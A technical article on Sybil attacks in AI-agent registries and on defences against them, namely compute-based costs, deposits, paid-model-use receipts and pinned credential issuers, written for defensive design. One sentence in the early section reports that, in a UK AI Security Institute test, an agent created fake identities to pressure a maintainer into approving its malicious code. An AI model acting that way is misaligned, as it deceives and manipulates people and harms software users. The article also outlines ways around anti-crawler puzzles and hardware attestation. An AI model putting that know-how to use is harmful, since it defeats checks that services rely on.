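# Limiting fake agent identities with minimum compute spending and issuer credentials

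## How one operator comes to hold many agent identities, and two controls against it

In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities to an online service to gain influence or benefits meant for many participants. The attacker may want to outvote the other members of a network, raise a product's reputation, or collect a free allowance repeatedly. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the name to a weakness of peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data and do work for one another without a central server. Brian Zill, Douceur's colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the term, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Members of the Cypherpunks mailing list had earlier called the same practice pseudospoofing.

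The participants in such a service may now be AI agents. An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. An *agent identity* is the key pair or account under which a service knows an agent. The *operator* is the person, group or organisation that controls what the identity does, and the *verifier* is the service that decides whether to admit it. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization* that a system may be unable to tell whether two identities share a controller, so the number of identities may not equal the number of controlling parties. A verifier can directly count only the identities.

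*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists Sybil attacks among the failures to expect where agents meet strangers and no authority vouches for newcomers. Reputation is an obvious target. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes how, in open markets where agents choose and pay for services without human review, an attacker can use easily created identities to fabricate feedback that makes a bad provider look good. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged 96% of the feedback in one blockchain's agent registry as Sybil. Agents can also start such an attack themselves. In a 2026 cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer to approve the agent's malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident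 Report*.

In an invented registry, agents rate services such as translation tools and market-data feeds. Each identity's rating of a service counts once, and only while the identity stays active. An attacker who sells one of these services wants 1,000 identities for six months. If 250 honest agents have rated the service, the attacker's ratings make up four-fifths of the total. More generally, *s* false identities among *h* honest ones supply a share of the ratings equal to *s*/(*s* + *h*). The attacker therefore needs half as many false identities as honest ones to supply a third of the ratings, and an equal number to supply half.

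### Why another identity costs almost nothing

A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Any computer can generate one from random numbers in a fraction of a second, without anyone's permission. Keeping the identity active afterwards takes almost as little computation. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, measured the computation needed for a "signed heartbeat", a short message that each identity signs in every period to show that it is still present. One laptop core kept about 80,000 identities active in a two-second period. At that rate, the attacker's 1,000 identities would occupy a little over one per cent of one core.

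An agent needs a key, a model and instructions, but the model and instructions are easy to copy. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a bundle of an identifier, keys, declared capabilities, a reference to a model and a level of autonomy. Two copies need to differ only in their identifier and keys. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who can register valid identifiers and duplicate models at negligible cost. It also notes that agents from the same release share a fingerprint of the model's weights, so two honest agents look much like two copies run by one attacker.

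The attacker may not need to run 1,000 agents, because one agent, or a script with no model, can hold 1,000 keys and sign a rating with each. The attacker's costs grow with the number of identities only if each identity must do its own paid work, which the registry as described does not require.

The security company Wiz gained access to the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit the rate of sign-ups, so anyone could register agents in a loop. Neowin reported that one security researcher created more than 400,000 accounts in a demonstration. Excluding all of those would still leave about 65 agents per owner.

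A later study, *Form Without Function* (April 2026), points the other way. It examined 106,916 X handles linked to Moltbook agents, found that 99.99% had exactly one agent, and concludes that the platform had no bot farms. That conclusion depends on each handle belonging to a different person, but handles take little effort to create, and 71% of those in the study had a default picture and no biography. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 31% of owner accounts had no followers, and that 31% of the first 22,020 agents fell into groups with serial names, the largest containing 167 agents. Serial names do not prove that the agents shared an operator. Neither study establishes how many operators there were, because both rely on identities that one operator can create in large numbers.

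### Impersonation and multiplication

Digital signatures offer good protection against impersonation, which is using an identity that belongs to someone else, but not against multiplication, which is making many valid identities. To rule out impersonation, the verifier sends the agent a fresh random message, the agent signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key on record. Someone who has only the public key cannot produce the signature.

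Ramil and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot impersonate another agent, assuming that nobody can forge signatures and that each identifier belongs to exactly one entity. To present another agent's identifier, the attacker would need to forge a signature. If the attacker presents their own identifier instead, the signature is genuine and the system correctly identifies them as its owner. The second case involves no impersonation, so an operator with 1,000 keys can repeat it 1,000 times and pass every check.

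Ramil and colleagues title their theorem "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but a remark below it limits the result to impersonation. They rely instead on the fee for registering each identity on a blockchain to resist mass creation.

Moltbook had both weaknesses. Its database exposed every agent's access token, so anyone who found the tokens could post as any agent on the site. The site's operators fixed this within hours of Wiz's warning, but securing tokens does not stop a person from registering new agents in a loop.

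### What a verifier can learn by testing resources

Signatures cannot show that two identities have different operators, but some other test might. Douceur examined what is possible without a trusted authority, under conditions chosen to favour the defender. Every message reaches every participant within a bounded time, and an attacker cannot block the network. Participants can use public-key cryptography, which no attacker can break. Honest participants follow the rules and present one identity each, while dishonest ones may do anything their resources allow. The model excludes only direct physical links between participants, because a private cable would itself identify whoever is at the other end. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on a real network.

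Without an authority, a verifier can rely on its own tests or on the word of identities it has already accepted. Two remote parties can convince a verifier that they are distinct only by performing a task that one party could not perform alone, so the verifier's own tests use up some scarce resource. Douceur proposed a puzzle that tests computation. The verifier sends a large random value *y*, and the identity must find values *x* and *z* such that a hash of *x*, *y* and *z*, joined together, ends in *n* zero bits. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, so the identity can find an answer only by trial and error. The work is proportional to 2^(*n*−1), so each additional zero doubles it, but the verifier can check an answer with a single calculation. To test bandwidth, the verifier can accept only replies that arrive within a short interval. To test storage, it can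 send each identity a large block of incompressible data and later ask for excerpts.

The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. If the registry sizes its puzzle for a small laptop, an attacker who rents a thousand times the laptop's computing power can get 1,000 identities. The puzzle measures the total computing power behind a set of identities, and that power may belong to a thousand people or to one.

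Even that measurement requires all the identities to take the test at the same time. Suppose the registry gives each newcomer a ten-second puzzle on arrival. The attacker's laptop can solve the puzzles one after another, finishing 1,000 in under three hours. Given enough time, it could pass for any number of identities. The attacker needs the power of 1,000 laptops only if all 1,000 identities face the same ten-second deadline. Storage is a partial exception, since a verifier can keep the disk occupied by repeatedly asking for excerpts of the stored data, but this also keeps honest participants' disks mostly full.

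Letting existing identities vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If a newcomer needs *q* identities to vouch for it, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. An attacker with the resources for only one identity can also gain from vouching if the honest participants run their tests at different times. It presents one identity to the first *q* participants, a second to the next *q*, and so on. With 300 honest participants and *q* = 3, this yields 100 identities.

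Douceur drew three conditions from these results. All participants must have nearly the same resources. They must all test every identity at the same time. Where they rely on vouching, the number of vouchers must exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. He considered these conditions unattainable in a large distributed system and concluded that someone has to vouch for the correspondence between identities and the parties behind them.

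This authority may not be obvious. A network that derives each node's identity from its internet address depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, even if its designers never considered them. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change in how addresses are allocated could undermine such a network's security.

Douceur's argument is strong against any claim to have shown that identities are distinct, but weaker against the more modest aim of making false identities expensive. Douceur was writing about networks of many verifiers, which would all have to coordinate, whereas the invented registry is a single verifier and can set one deadline for everybody. Maleki and colleagues make simultaneous testing a condition of their scheme, in which every identity must complete a fresh computation before a shared deadline in each period. In their measurements, one core then supported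 one active identity per period, compared with 80,000 under the signed heartbeat. Unequal resources remain a problem, since an attacker can rent more cores than an honest participant owns.

### A minimum spend and a pinned issuer

The first control is also a resource test, but it requires evidence of money spent on computing. To be admitted or stay active under a *minimum spend*, each identity must show that it has spent at least a set amount on compute. The evidence is a *usage receipt*, a signed record from a compute or model provider of what the identity used and what the provider charged. The control is meant to limit how many identities an operator can afford to keep. The laptop in Douceur's proof can be reused after each puzzle, but a dollar paid to a provider for one identity cannot pay for the next unless the attacker finds a way to get it back. The spending has to recur because,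 as Maleki and colleagues observe, an identity created for a one-off price *K* and kept for *T* periods costs only *K*/*T* per period. They count cost by the *identity-window*, one identity kept active for one period. With monthly periods, the attacker in the example needs 6,000 identity-windows, each with its own spend. Recurring payments bound the total bill but, as they also note, not the computing resources that an attacker runs at any one moment.

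The second control reintroduces a trusted authority. An *issuer* is a party that signs statements about an identity or its operator, and a *credential* is a signed statement that the identity can present to a verifier. It might state that the operator is a registered company, a customer in good standing, or, under schemes known as proof of personhood, a human being who has not enrolled before. An attacker can create its own issuer key and sign 1,000 credentials with it, so a valid signature is not enough. The registry must obtain the issuer's key beforehand, independently of the identity that presents the credential, and store it. An issuer whose key the verifier has stored in this way is a *pinned issuer*. Accepting credentials only from pinned issuers prevents false identities from vouching for further false identities. The number of identities one operator can then bring in depends on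 the issuer's rules. If the issuer gives each customer at most five credentials, and can recognise a customer who returns under another name, the attacker needs 200 separate customers to reach 1,000. If it gives a credential to every account that asks, the attacker can get all 1,000 by automating the requests.

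## Choosing what an identity must spend

A service can require each identity to commit money or computation. The simplest requirement is a fee. The service can also require the solution to a hash puzzle, the output of a computation that has to run one step after another, a deposit (or *stake*) that stays locked while the identity is active, or evidence of paid model use, meaning queries that a language-model provider answered and charged for. Under any of these requirements, 1,000 identities take more resources than one, but an attacker can avoid far more of the burden under some than under others.

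### Junk mail and the first computational prices

The idea of requiring computation comes from work on junk email. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that anyone sending a message should first compute a moderately hard function of it. They preferred this to charging money because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. They defined a *pricing function* as one that takes moderate effort to compute and very little to check. Computing it for many inputs must also take about as much work per input as computing it for one. One of their candidates is the square root of a number modulo a 1,024-bit prime. The methods they knew of needed about a thousand multiplications to find the root, while checking it takes one.

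The sender would apply the function to the message, its destination and the time, and the recipient's software would discard any message with the wrong time. For access to other resources, Dwork and Naor suggested applying the function to the user's identifier and the date and time of the request, which is close to requiring a separate computation for each identity in each time window. They also warned against functions that become easy to compute after some preparatory work, because a bulk mailer would do that work once and use it for every message.

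Adam Back proposed a similar scheme in 1997 without knowing of their work, and described it more fully in Back (2002), *Hashcash*. The sender searches by trial and error, as in Douceur's puzzle, for a string whose hash begins with a set number of zero bits. The string contains the name of the service, so a solution for one server is worthless at another. The server keeps a list of used solutions so that nobody can reuse them. A determined attacker could still spend a year preparing solutions that all become valid on the same day, so Back proposed including a *beacon*, a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers. A server that can reply to the sender can instead issue its own fresh challenge, and make it harder when traffic is heavy.

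Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, tried to work out how hard a puzzle should be from real figures for email. They supposed that a spammer's machine cost $1 a day to run, that the spammer wanted another $1 in profit, and that advertisers would pay up to 0.1 cents a message. The spammer would then need to send 2,000 messages a day, so a puzzle must take 43 seconds to deny the spammer that profit. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, so the spammer needed to send 33 times as many. But spammers would buy fast machines. The best puzzles available, which Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) described in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, depended on memory speed and still ran about four times faster on a good workstation than on a set-top box. That reduced the margin between honest use and abuse from 33 to 8.

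The limit would have to be even lower if spammers hijacked other people's computers. With a million hijacked machines, holding spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages per day, only about four times the honest average. Laurie and Clayton then examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. One of the hourly limits derived from their two calculations would have obstructed 5% of legitimate users, and the other 13%. They concluded that requiring the same amount of computation from everyone could not work, and that a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest and dishonest senders could do.

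The registry in the earlier example is in a somewhat better position than an email system, where honest users differ greatly in how much they send. Each honest agent needs only one identity, while the attacker needs 1,000. But honest agents still differ in what they can pay. If an extra false identity earns the attacker $3 a month and a hobbyist would withdraw an agent at $2, no single price keeps out the attacker and retains the hobbyist. Attackers can also use hijacked resources, which someone else pays for.

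### Three ways a recurring cost fails

Charging repeatedly does not ensure that an attacker's bill keeps growing. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues define *C*(*s*,*T*) as the least that any attacker must spend to keep *s* identities active in each of *T* periods, leaving aside the cost of creating them. They measure it in *honest units*, one unit being what an honest participant spends to keep one identity active for one period. The requirement they set is

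*C*(*s*,*T*) ≥ *sT*/*A*

for every number of identities and periods. *A* is the attacker's cost advantage, and is never less than 1. For the 6,000 identity-windows in the registry example, *A* = 1 gives a minimum of 6,000 honest units. With *A* = 7 the minimum is about 857, and with *A* = 3,500 it is less than two.

A *carried-over* cost fails because the attacker spends once and benefits in later periods. Phone numbers, internet addresses and some of the hash puzzles that websites now use against AI crawlers have this weakness. The widely known Anubis asks a visitor's browser to solve a puzzle before it shows the page. Zakaria (2026), whose AI assistant wrote a tool to get past it, points out that a crawler can store the resulting cookie and reuse it, so its computation per page falls towards zero, while a human visitor loses seconds. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026)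 reports that Anubis's own documentation says puzzles should accompany stronger checks.

With a *shared* cost, one payment supports many identities. If at most five identities can use one address and the attacker has to pay for the address again in every period, the total cost falls to a fifth but still grows with the number of identities. Without a limit on sharing, the cost per identity can fall almost to nothing.

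An attacker may have to repeat some work for each identity, yet that work can still be *negligible* on the attacker's equipment. For example, signing a heartbeat takes microseconds.

Carrying over and sharing can occur together. Suppose each identity needs an address with a one-time cost of $10, and a single $20 monthly subscription serves them all. Keeping 1,000 identities for six months then costs $10,120, or $1.69 per identity-window. Keeping them for five years costs $11,200, or 19 cents per identity-window. The attacker's average cost keeps falling even though the registry sees a payment every month.

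### Four conditions for a cost that keeps growing

Maleki and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee the bound, and a scheme that meets them without payments. The scheme relies on a *verifiable delay function*, a computation that takes a minimum time even on parallel hardware and is quick to check. Their function repeatedly squares an element of a mathematical group for a fixed number of steps. Each step needs the previous result, so adding processors doesn't make it finish sooner. Anyone who knew the size of the group could skip most of the steps, but the scheme uses groups whose size nobody knows how to find in the time available. The computation also produces a short proof, so a verifier can check the answer without repeating the work.

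At the start of each period, a beacon publishes a random value. Each identity hashes its public key together with the period number and the beacon value, and the hash determines the group in which the identity must do its squaring. The identity signs the result and sends it to a log that records when it arrives. The verifier accepts only results that arrive before a shared deadline.

*Identity binding* means that each piece of work counts for one identity in one period. If the hash omits the public key, the attacker can do the computation once and sign the same result with all 1,000 keys. If the hash includes the key but omits the period and the beacon value, the attacker can do 1,000 computations once and reuse them in every later period.

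*Freshness* means that work done before the period starts is useless. Without a beacon, the attacker knows every input in advance, so in the registry, a laptop that needs ten seconds per computation could prepare all 6,000 identity-windows in under 17 hours. The total work is the same as before, but one machine can do it.

The *shared deadline* also limits how many identities one processor can support. Suppose identities must report every hour, the computation takes an honest laptop ten seconds, and the attacker's processor is seven times as fast. If all identities share the same ten-second slot, the processor can serve seven of them. It could serve about 2,500 in turn if their deadlines were spread across the hour. PoVF and Delay Towers, two earlier designs based on delay functions, lack both a common deadline and a fresh public value, so Maleki and colleagues argue that neither guarantees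 a limit on identities per processor.

The fourth condition, *sequential, non-batchable work*, concerns how much processor time an identity must use. Each result must occupy a processor for a minimum time, and computing many results together must take as much work as computing them separately. A signed heartbeat meets the other three conditions but not this one. Hash puzzles also fail it in practice, because a chip can try many candidates in parallel.

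To derive the bound, suppose an honest device needs *t* seconds for one result and the attacker's fastest processor needs at least *t*/*A*. Every identity requires its own result, and work for one period cannot be reused in another, so *s* identities over *T* periods take at least *sTt*/*A* seconds of processor time. Dividing by *t* gives *sT*/*A* honest units. In the delay-function scheme, identity binding and sequential work are enough to guarantee this minimum. Freshness and the shared deadline also limit how many identities a given amount of hardware can support at once.

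The conditions are sufficient, but another design might reach the same bound without them. The claim that batching saves no work is partly an assumption. Maleki and colleagues prove it for algorithms that use only the basic operations of the group. No known attack does better, but a better algorithm might exist, and one that halved the work would also halve the bound.

### What the measurements show

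The delay function limited one core to one identity per period, compared with 80,000 under the signed heartbeat. One core needed 194 seconds to compute results for a batch of 1,000 identities, 970 times as long as for one, so batching gave no advantage. An attacker limited to eight cores tried to keep up to 32 identities active but never had more than eight accepted in a period. The verifier also rejected all 25 attempts to cheat, such as by replaying an old result, guessing the beacon value or using another identity's work. These tests covered known attacks on two machines, so they support the assumptions but don't prove them.

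The schemes differ most in *A*. The fastest known processor program performs about 360,000 squarings a second, against 174,000 on a median desktop or laptop and 46,000 on a small rented machine. *A* is therefore about 2 if the honest participant uses the median computer and about 8 if they use the rented one. Maleki and colleagues also consider a purpose-built chip 3.6 times faster than the best processor, which would raise the higher value to about 28. No such chip is known to be in use, and an attacker might build a better one. For hash puzzles, *A* lies between 10^3 and 10^7, because a graphics card can do the work of about 3,500 honest cores and a Bitcoin mining machine can do the work of tens of millions.

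An attacker's maximum share of the active identities follows directly. If *P* processors can each complete *r* results in a slot, they support at most *Pr* identities. Among *N* honest identities, the attacker's share is therefore at most

*Pr*/(*N* + *Pr*).

An attacker with 100 processors, each producing two results, could hold 200 of 1,200 identities, or 16.7%, if the other 1,000 are honest. Registering more keys wouldn't increase that share. Against 10,000 honest participants, Maleki and colleagues calculate that one core could hold 89% of the active identities under the heartbeat, and one graphics card could hold 26% under hash puzzles. Under the delay function with *A* = 7, one core could hold 0.07% and 1,000 cores could hold 41%.

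However, processor time is cheap. The lowest cloud price that Maleki and colleagues found in October 2026 was about 1.6 cents per core-hour. At that price, requiring ten seconds of honest work every hour sets a lower bound of less than one cent per identity per month. A million identities would cost at least $4,500 a month. The attacker would also need about 143,000 cores at the same moment in every period. Renting them only for the slots, with a minimum charge of one minute each time, would cost about $27,000 a month, and renting them continuously would cost about $1.6 million a month.

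The need for simultaneous hardware does little to deter a small attacker. The 1,000 identities in the example would require 143 cores, which would cost $27 a month if rented only for the slots. If the registry kept its monthly periods, with one ten-second computation in each, the lower bound on the cost of all 1,000 would be under one cent a month. A delay function therefore costs a small attacker a noticeable amount only if periods are frequent or computations are long, and either change increases honest participants' work in the same proportion.

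A fee makes fake identities much more expensive. At $1 per identity per month, the same 1,000 identities cost $1,000 a month, more than 200 times the lower bound with hourly checks. The fee also meets the requirement exactly, with *A* = 1, because everyone pays the same amount for every identity-window. But it requires a payment system, ties identities to financial accounts, and sets no limit on how many identities a rich attacker can have at once.

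### Locked stake and other things an attacker can keep

An attacker with 1,000 identities needs 1,000 deposits, just as they would need 1,000 fees, but can reuse the deposits in later periods. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Maleki, Sainz and colleagues identify four properties that together let an attacker avoid a growing cost. The attacker can divide the resource among identities, transfer it between them, and reuse it in later periods, and total influence depends only on the total amount held. If all four apply, the attacker buys enough for *s* identities once and keeps it. The only further cost is coordination, which they assume grows more slowly than *sT*, where *T* is the number of periods. The cost per identity per period then approaches zero as the numbers of identities and periods grow.

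Mining hardware, storage and financial stake all have these properties. Changing the voting or admission rules cannot restore a cost proportional to *sT* while all four properties remain, so a designer has to remove at least one. Spent money meets this requirement because it cannot be reused, even though money is easy to divide and transfer. The electricity that runs a mining machine meets it for the same reason, but the machine itself can be reused.

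The result also explains why a resource with many visible participants may be more concentrated than it appears. The four largest Bitcoin mining pools have routinely controlled over half of the network's computing power, and in 2023 one service, Lido, controlled about 30% of the stake in Ethereum, another large blockchain.

The argument needs a qualification when applied to deposits. Maleki and colleagues count only new spending, but money in a deposit could have earned interest elsewhere. At 5% a year, a $100 deposit costs its owner about 42 cents a month in lost interest, or roughly $417 a month for 1,000 identities. This cost recurs and grows with the number of identities. If each deposit backs only one identity, deposits also limit how many identities an attacker can have at one time, since 1,000 identities tie up $100,000. The registry cannot claim that the attacker has spent the $100,000,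 because the money is returned at the end. The threat of confiscation may matter more than the lost interest, but it is effective only if the registry can prove misconduct.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* also identifies resources for which spending does have to grow in proportion to *sT*. These must have a maximum rate for each participant, be impossible to transfer, and expire at the end of the period. Examples are a person's attention during a live test and a secure device that can certify only one identity at a time. Real versions often don't meet these conditions, as Maleki and colleagues acknowledge, because people rent out devices, sell verified accounts and pay others to take tests.

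### Can honest participants pay less than the attacker?

All the schemes so far require honest participants to spend resources in every period, whether or not anyone is attacking. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out a common argument that the defenders will soon spend more than the target is worth. If they spend less than that value, an attacker can profit by outspending them, and they have to spend enough every time because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

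*Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) defines *resource burning* as the verifiable consumption of a resource, such as computation, bandwidth or human effort. Stake does not qualify, because holding it consumes nothing. The consumed resource can serve a useful purpose. For example, one widely used human test had people transcribe scanned words that computers could not read.

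*Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020), by the same researchers, describes Ergo, a scheme in which newcomers must spend more during an attack. Each newcomer spends one unit, plus one more for every identity that joined within the time it normally takes for about one honest newcomer to arrive. Suppose the registry has 250 members and usually gains one honest agent an hour. An attacker who adds 20 identities within an hour must spend 1 + 2 + … + 20, or 210 units, and an honest agent who arrives next must spend 21. When *x* false identities arrive for each honest one, the attacker's spending grows roughly as *x*² and the honest newcomer's as *x*.

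If identities only had to spend compute on entry, they could then stay without spending any more. When arrivals and departures together exceed one-eleventh of the membership, Ergo makes every identity solve a one-unit challenge in the same short round and removes those that fail. If *B* is the attacker's rate of spending and *J* is the rate at which honest participants join, honest participants together spend at a rate that grows as √(*BJ*) + *J*. When a large attacker spends 100 times more, honest participants therefore spend only about 10 times more. In simulations with data from real networks, honest participants spent up to 100 times less with Ergo than with earlier defences.

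This addresses a weakness that Maleki and colleagues acknowledge in their scheme, where honest participants spend as much when there is no attack as during one. But Ergo's guarantee that false identities always make up less than a sixth of the total depends on how much hardware the attacker has. The proof assumes that when everyone is solving challenges at once, the attacker can solve at most one-eighteenth of them. Gupta and colleagues chose that figure to simplify the analysis and say that larger values are possible. A registry with 250 honest agents is too small to rely on the one-eighteenth assumption. An attacker can exceed that share with three fast cores if the challenge is a delay function with *A* = 7, and can solve over 90% of the challenges with one graphics card if it is a hash puzzle.

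Ergo suits a service whose honest members together have far more of the resource than an attacker could rent. A smaller service could adopt Ergo's rising entry requirement so that sudden waves of registrations use a lot of the resource, but an attacker who added one identity every few hours would spend little more on each than an honest newcomer. The service would still need to make admitted identities spend some of the resource in every period.

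### Making agents pay for model use

Agents already use language model output, which costs money. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) argue that this output makes a better charge than the older puzzles. Models can now solve the picture tests meant to exclude machines, graphics cards solve hash puzzles cheaply, and some agents cannot run puzzle software at all. They propose word puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, so the agent's model has to generate text to solve them. A browser agent needed two to five minutes to solve all the puzzles on a test website, while human participants took 11 minutes to solve some of them. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. The service therefore bears at least about a ninth of the cost it imposes, which is a narrow margin compared with hash puzzles, which cost almost nothing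 to set.

A model-based puzzle can also be very cheap to solve. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) designed questions about short invented reports to distinguish agents from simple scripts, not to make identities expensive. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (fragments of text) per answer. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, an answer costs 0.8 cents, so answering one question a month for each of the attacker's 1,000 identities would cost about $8 a month. The test does make it harder to run 1,000 keys from a script with no model, but a script can forward every question to the same model. An attacker with its own hardware could run a small model and pay no provider.

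Requiring a minimum spend, shown by receipts for ordinary use, makes puzzles unnecessary. If the registry can trust the receipts, the spend is equivalent to a fee paid to a third party. The total cost grows with *sT* if each payment counts for only one identity and one period. A receipt that shows a large balance on a shared account therefore fails in the same way as a shared subscription. If the registry counted tokens instead of dollars, price differences would matter again, and an attacker who buys tokens at a quarter of the usual price would have *A* = 4.

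The main advantage of requiring paid model use instead of a fee is that many honest agents would spend the money anyway, so a modest minimum may cost them nothing extra. An attacker who has a real use for the model output benefits in the same way. Paid model use or a plain fee suits the registry better than a puzzle because the registry's attacker wants a moderate number of identities for many months, which makes the bill large enough to matter and keeps it growing.

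| Resource | How the attacker's cost grows | Limit on identities active at once | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | The fee times *sT* | The attacker's budget | Making long-lived identities expensive, where the service can take payments |
| Hash puzzle | At least *sT*/*A*, with *A* from 10^3 to 10^7 | Weak, since one graphics card replaces thousands of honest cores | Slowing simple scripts and sudden bursts of requests |
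| Sequential computation | At least *sT*/*A*, with *A* of 2 to 8 on processors and about 28 on a hypothetical chip | About *A* per processor, given a shared deadline | Votes and draws that need many identities at the same moment, without payments |
| Locked stake | One recoverable deposit per identity, plus lost interest that grows with *sT* | The attacker's capital divided by the deposit | Services that can prove misconduct and confiscate the deposit |
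| Paid model use | The minimum times *sT*, if each payment counts once | The attacker's budget | Agents that already buy model use from a provider able to issue receipts |

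## Checking that the spending took place

Suppose the registry in the earlier example requires each identity to spend $20 a month on model use. The attacker's 1,000 identities should then cost $20,000 a month, but only if the registry can detect usage receipts that are forged, borrowed, reused or later turned back into cash.

### From a receipt to an amount that counts

The registry first checks the receipt's signature. It accepts receipts only from listed providers, whose public keys it stores beforehand, as it does for pinned issuers. Otherwise the attacker could pose as a provider and sign receipts for model use that never happened.

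The receipt must also contain the public key of the identity that presents it, and the identity must prove that it holds the matching private key. Otherwise a single $20 receipt could support all 1,000 identities, and the attacker could present receipts copied from honest customers. Current billing makes this check difficult. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE* that token usage is tied to an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying account, and not to an agent's cryptographic identity. They propose tracing usage by agent identity but leave the details to later work. Until providers adopt something similar, the registry can limit each paying account to one identity. Even a receipt with the right key does not show that the model on the bill is the one acting under the identity.

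The usage must also fall in the month it is meant to cover. If the registry accepted old receipts, an attacker could pay for one month and present the same receipts every month after that. The relevant date is when the model ran, not when the provider sent the invoice or the customer bought credit. An invoice dated 2 November may cover October, and a customer may buy credit in January and later ask for a refund without having used it.

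The same spending can be counted twice even when the identity and the month are correct. An identity that has spent $10 might submit the same receipt twice to reach $20. The registry therefore stores the unique number of every receipt it accepts and rejects any receipt whose number is already stored. It also needs a rule for overlapping records, because a monthly statement and the daily receipts for that month list the same spending under different numbers.

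*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) presents a small payment system for agents that prevents payment tokens from being reused. An agent that requests data without paying receives a price. After it pays, it gets a signed token that expires soon and works once. The system changes the token's status from "settled" to "consumed" in a single database step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed. In tests with simulated payments, it blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token and all 20 invalid tokens. It also recognised a repeated payment request and returned the earlier token instead of charging again. A registry similarly needs to recognise a repeated receipt and return the earlier result, because an honest agent may resend a receipt after losing its connection.

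Next, the registry recalculates the charge from the recorded usage and the price list in force when the model ran. This catches a receipt that shows $20 for a few cents' worth of tokens. For example, if input tokens cost $4 per million and output tokens cost $20 per million, 3 million input tokens and 600,000 output tokens cost $24. A receipt for any other amount needs an explanation, such as a discount on input that the provider had already processed and stored.

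The registry then deducts any part of the charge that the customer did not pay. If the customer in this example has a 10% discount and used $5 of free credit, the $24 charge falls to $16.60, which is below the minimum. Without this deduction, an attacker who opens 1,000 trial accounts with $20 of free credit each would meet the requirement without paying anything.

Refunds cause more trouble because they can come after admission. The registry could subtract a late refund from the next month's total, but that would not deter an attacker who needs the identities for only one month. It is safer to count a charge only after the refund period has ended, or to require the provider to certify that the charge is final.

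### What each kind of evidence proves

Some providers may not issue signed receipts, and a registry may not want to rely on a provider's word alone. Other evidence is available, but it may prove something different from what the registry needs.

A bank or card record proves that money moved between accounts, but not that the recipient did any computation in return. This matters less for admission than it would for a customer checking a service, since the registry mainly wants the identity to cost its operator money. But a recorded payment to a model provider could be for credit that the operator plans to have refunded.

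A receipt signed by the provider also shows the usage and the charge, as long as the provider is honest. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is concerned with providers that secretly run a smaller model than they advertise, and objects that such a receipt comes from the party the customer is trying to check. The registry mainly suspects the customer, and a large provider has little reason to lie for one customer among many. Receipts are therefore stronger evidence for admission than for Song's purpose, as long as the customer and the provider are independent.

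If a provider shows charges only on a billing page, the registry can use a proof drawn from an encrypted web session. A saved copy of the page is not enough. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that the customer's browser and the website share the secret key that authenticates the data between them, so the customer can use that key to produce an equally valid transcript with a different amount. A witness therefore has to take part during the session. In one method, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the customer and the witness set up the connection jointly so that neither has the whole key. The customer can later choose to reveal only part of the page, but cannot alter that part.

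Only the witness can fully trust such a proof, because the witness and the customer could have invented the session together. The registry can avoid this problem by acting as the witness. If it cannot be online at the time, it has to trust a stand-in, called a notary, or require several independent notaries to agree. Either way, it has to trust the provider's website.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) measured the delay from having a notary witness every call to a model. A first call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 2.5 seconds with the notary and 1.8 without, and by the 32nd message in a conversation each notarized call took 6.6 seconds. Such delays would not matter to a registry that checks one billing page a month. Grigor and colleagues assume that the model provider behaves as specified, so their method does not protect against a provider that colludes with its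 customer.

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a protected part of a processor that identifies the program running there. The registry has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can pass Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads without the protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an earlier attack on older memory that required less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes. The researchers who discovered that attack advised networks not to accept machines from arbitrary parties as trusted. A registry should likewise refuse attestations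 from an applicant's own server. A genuine attestation also does not show who paid for the computation.

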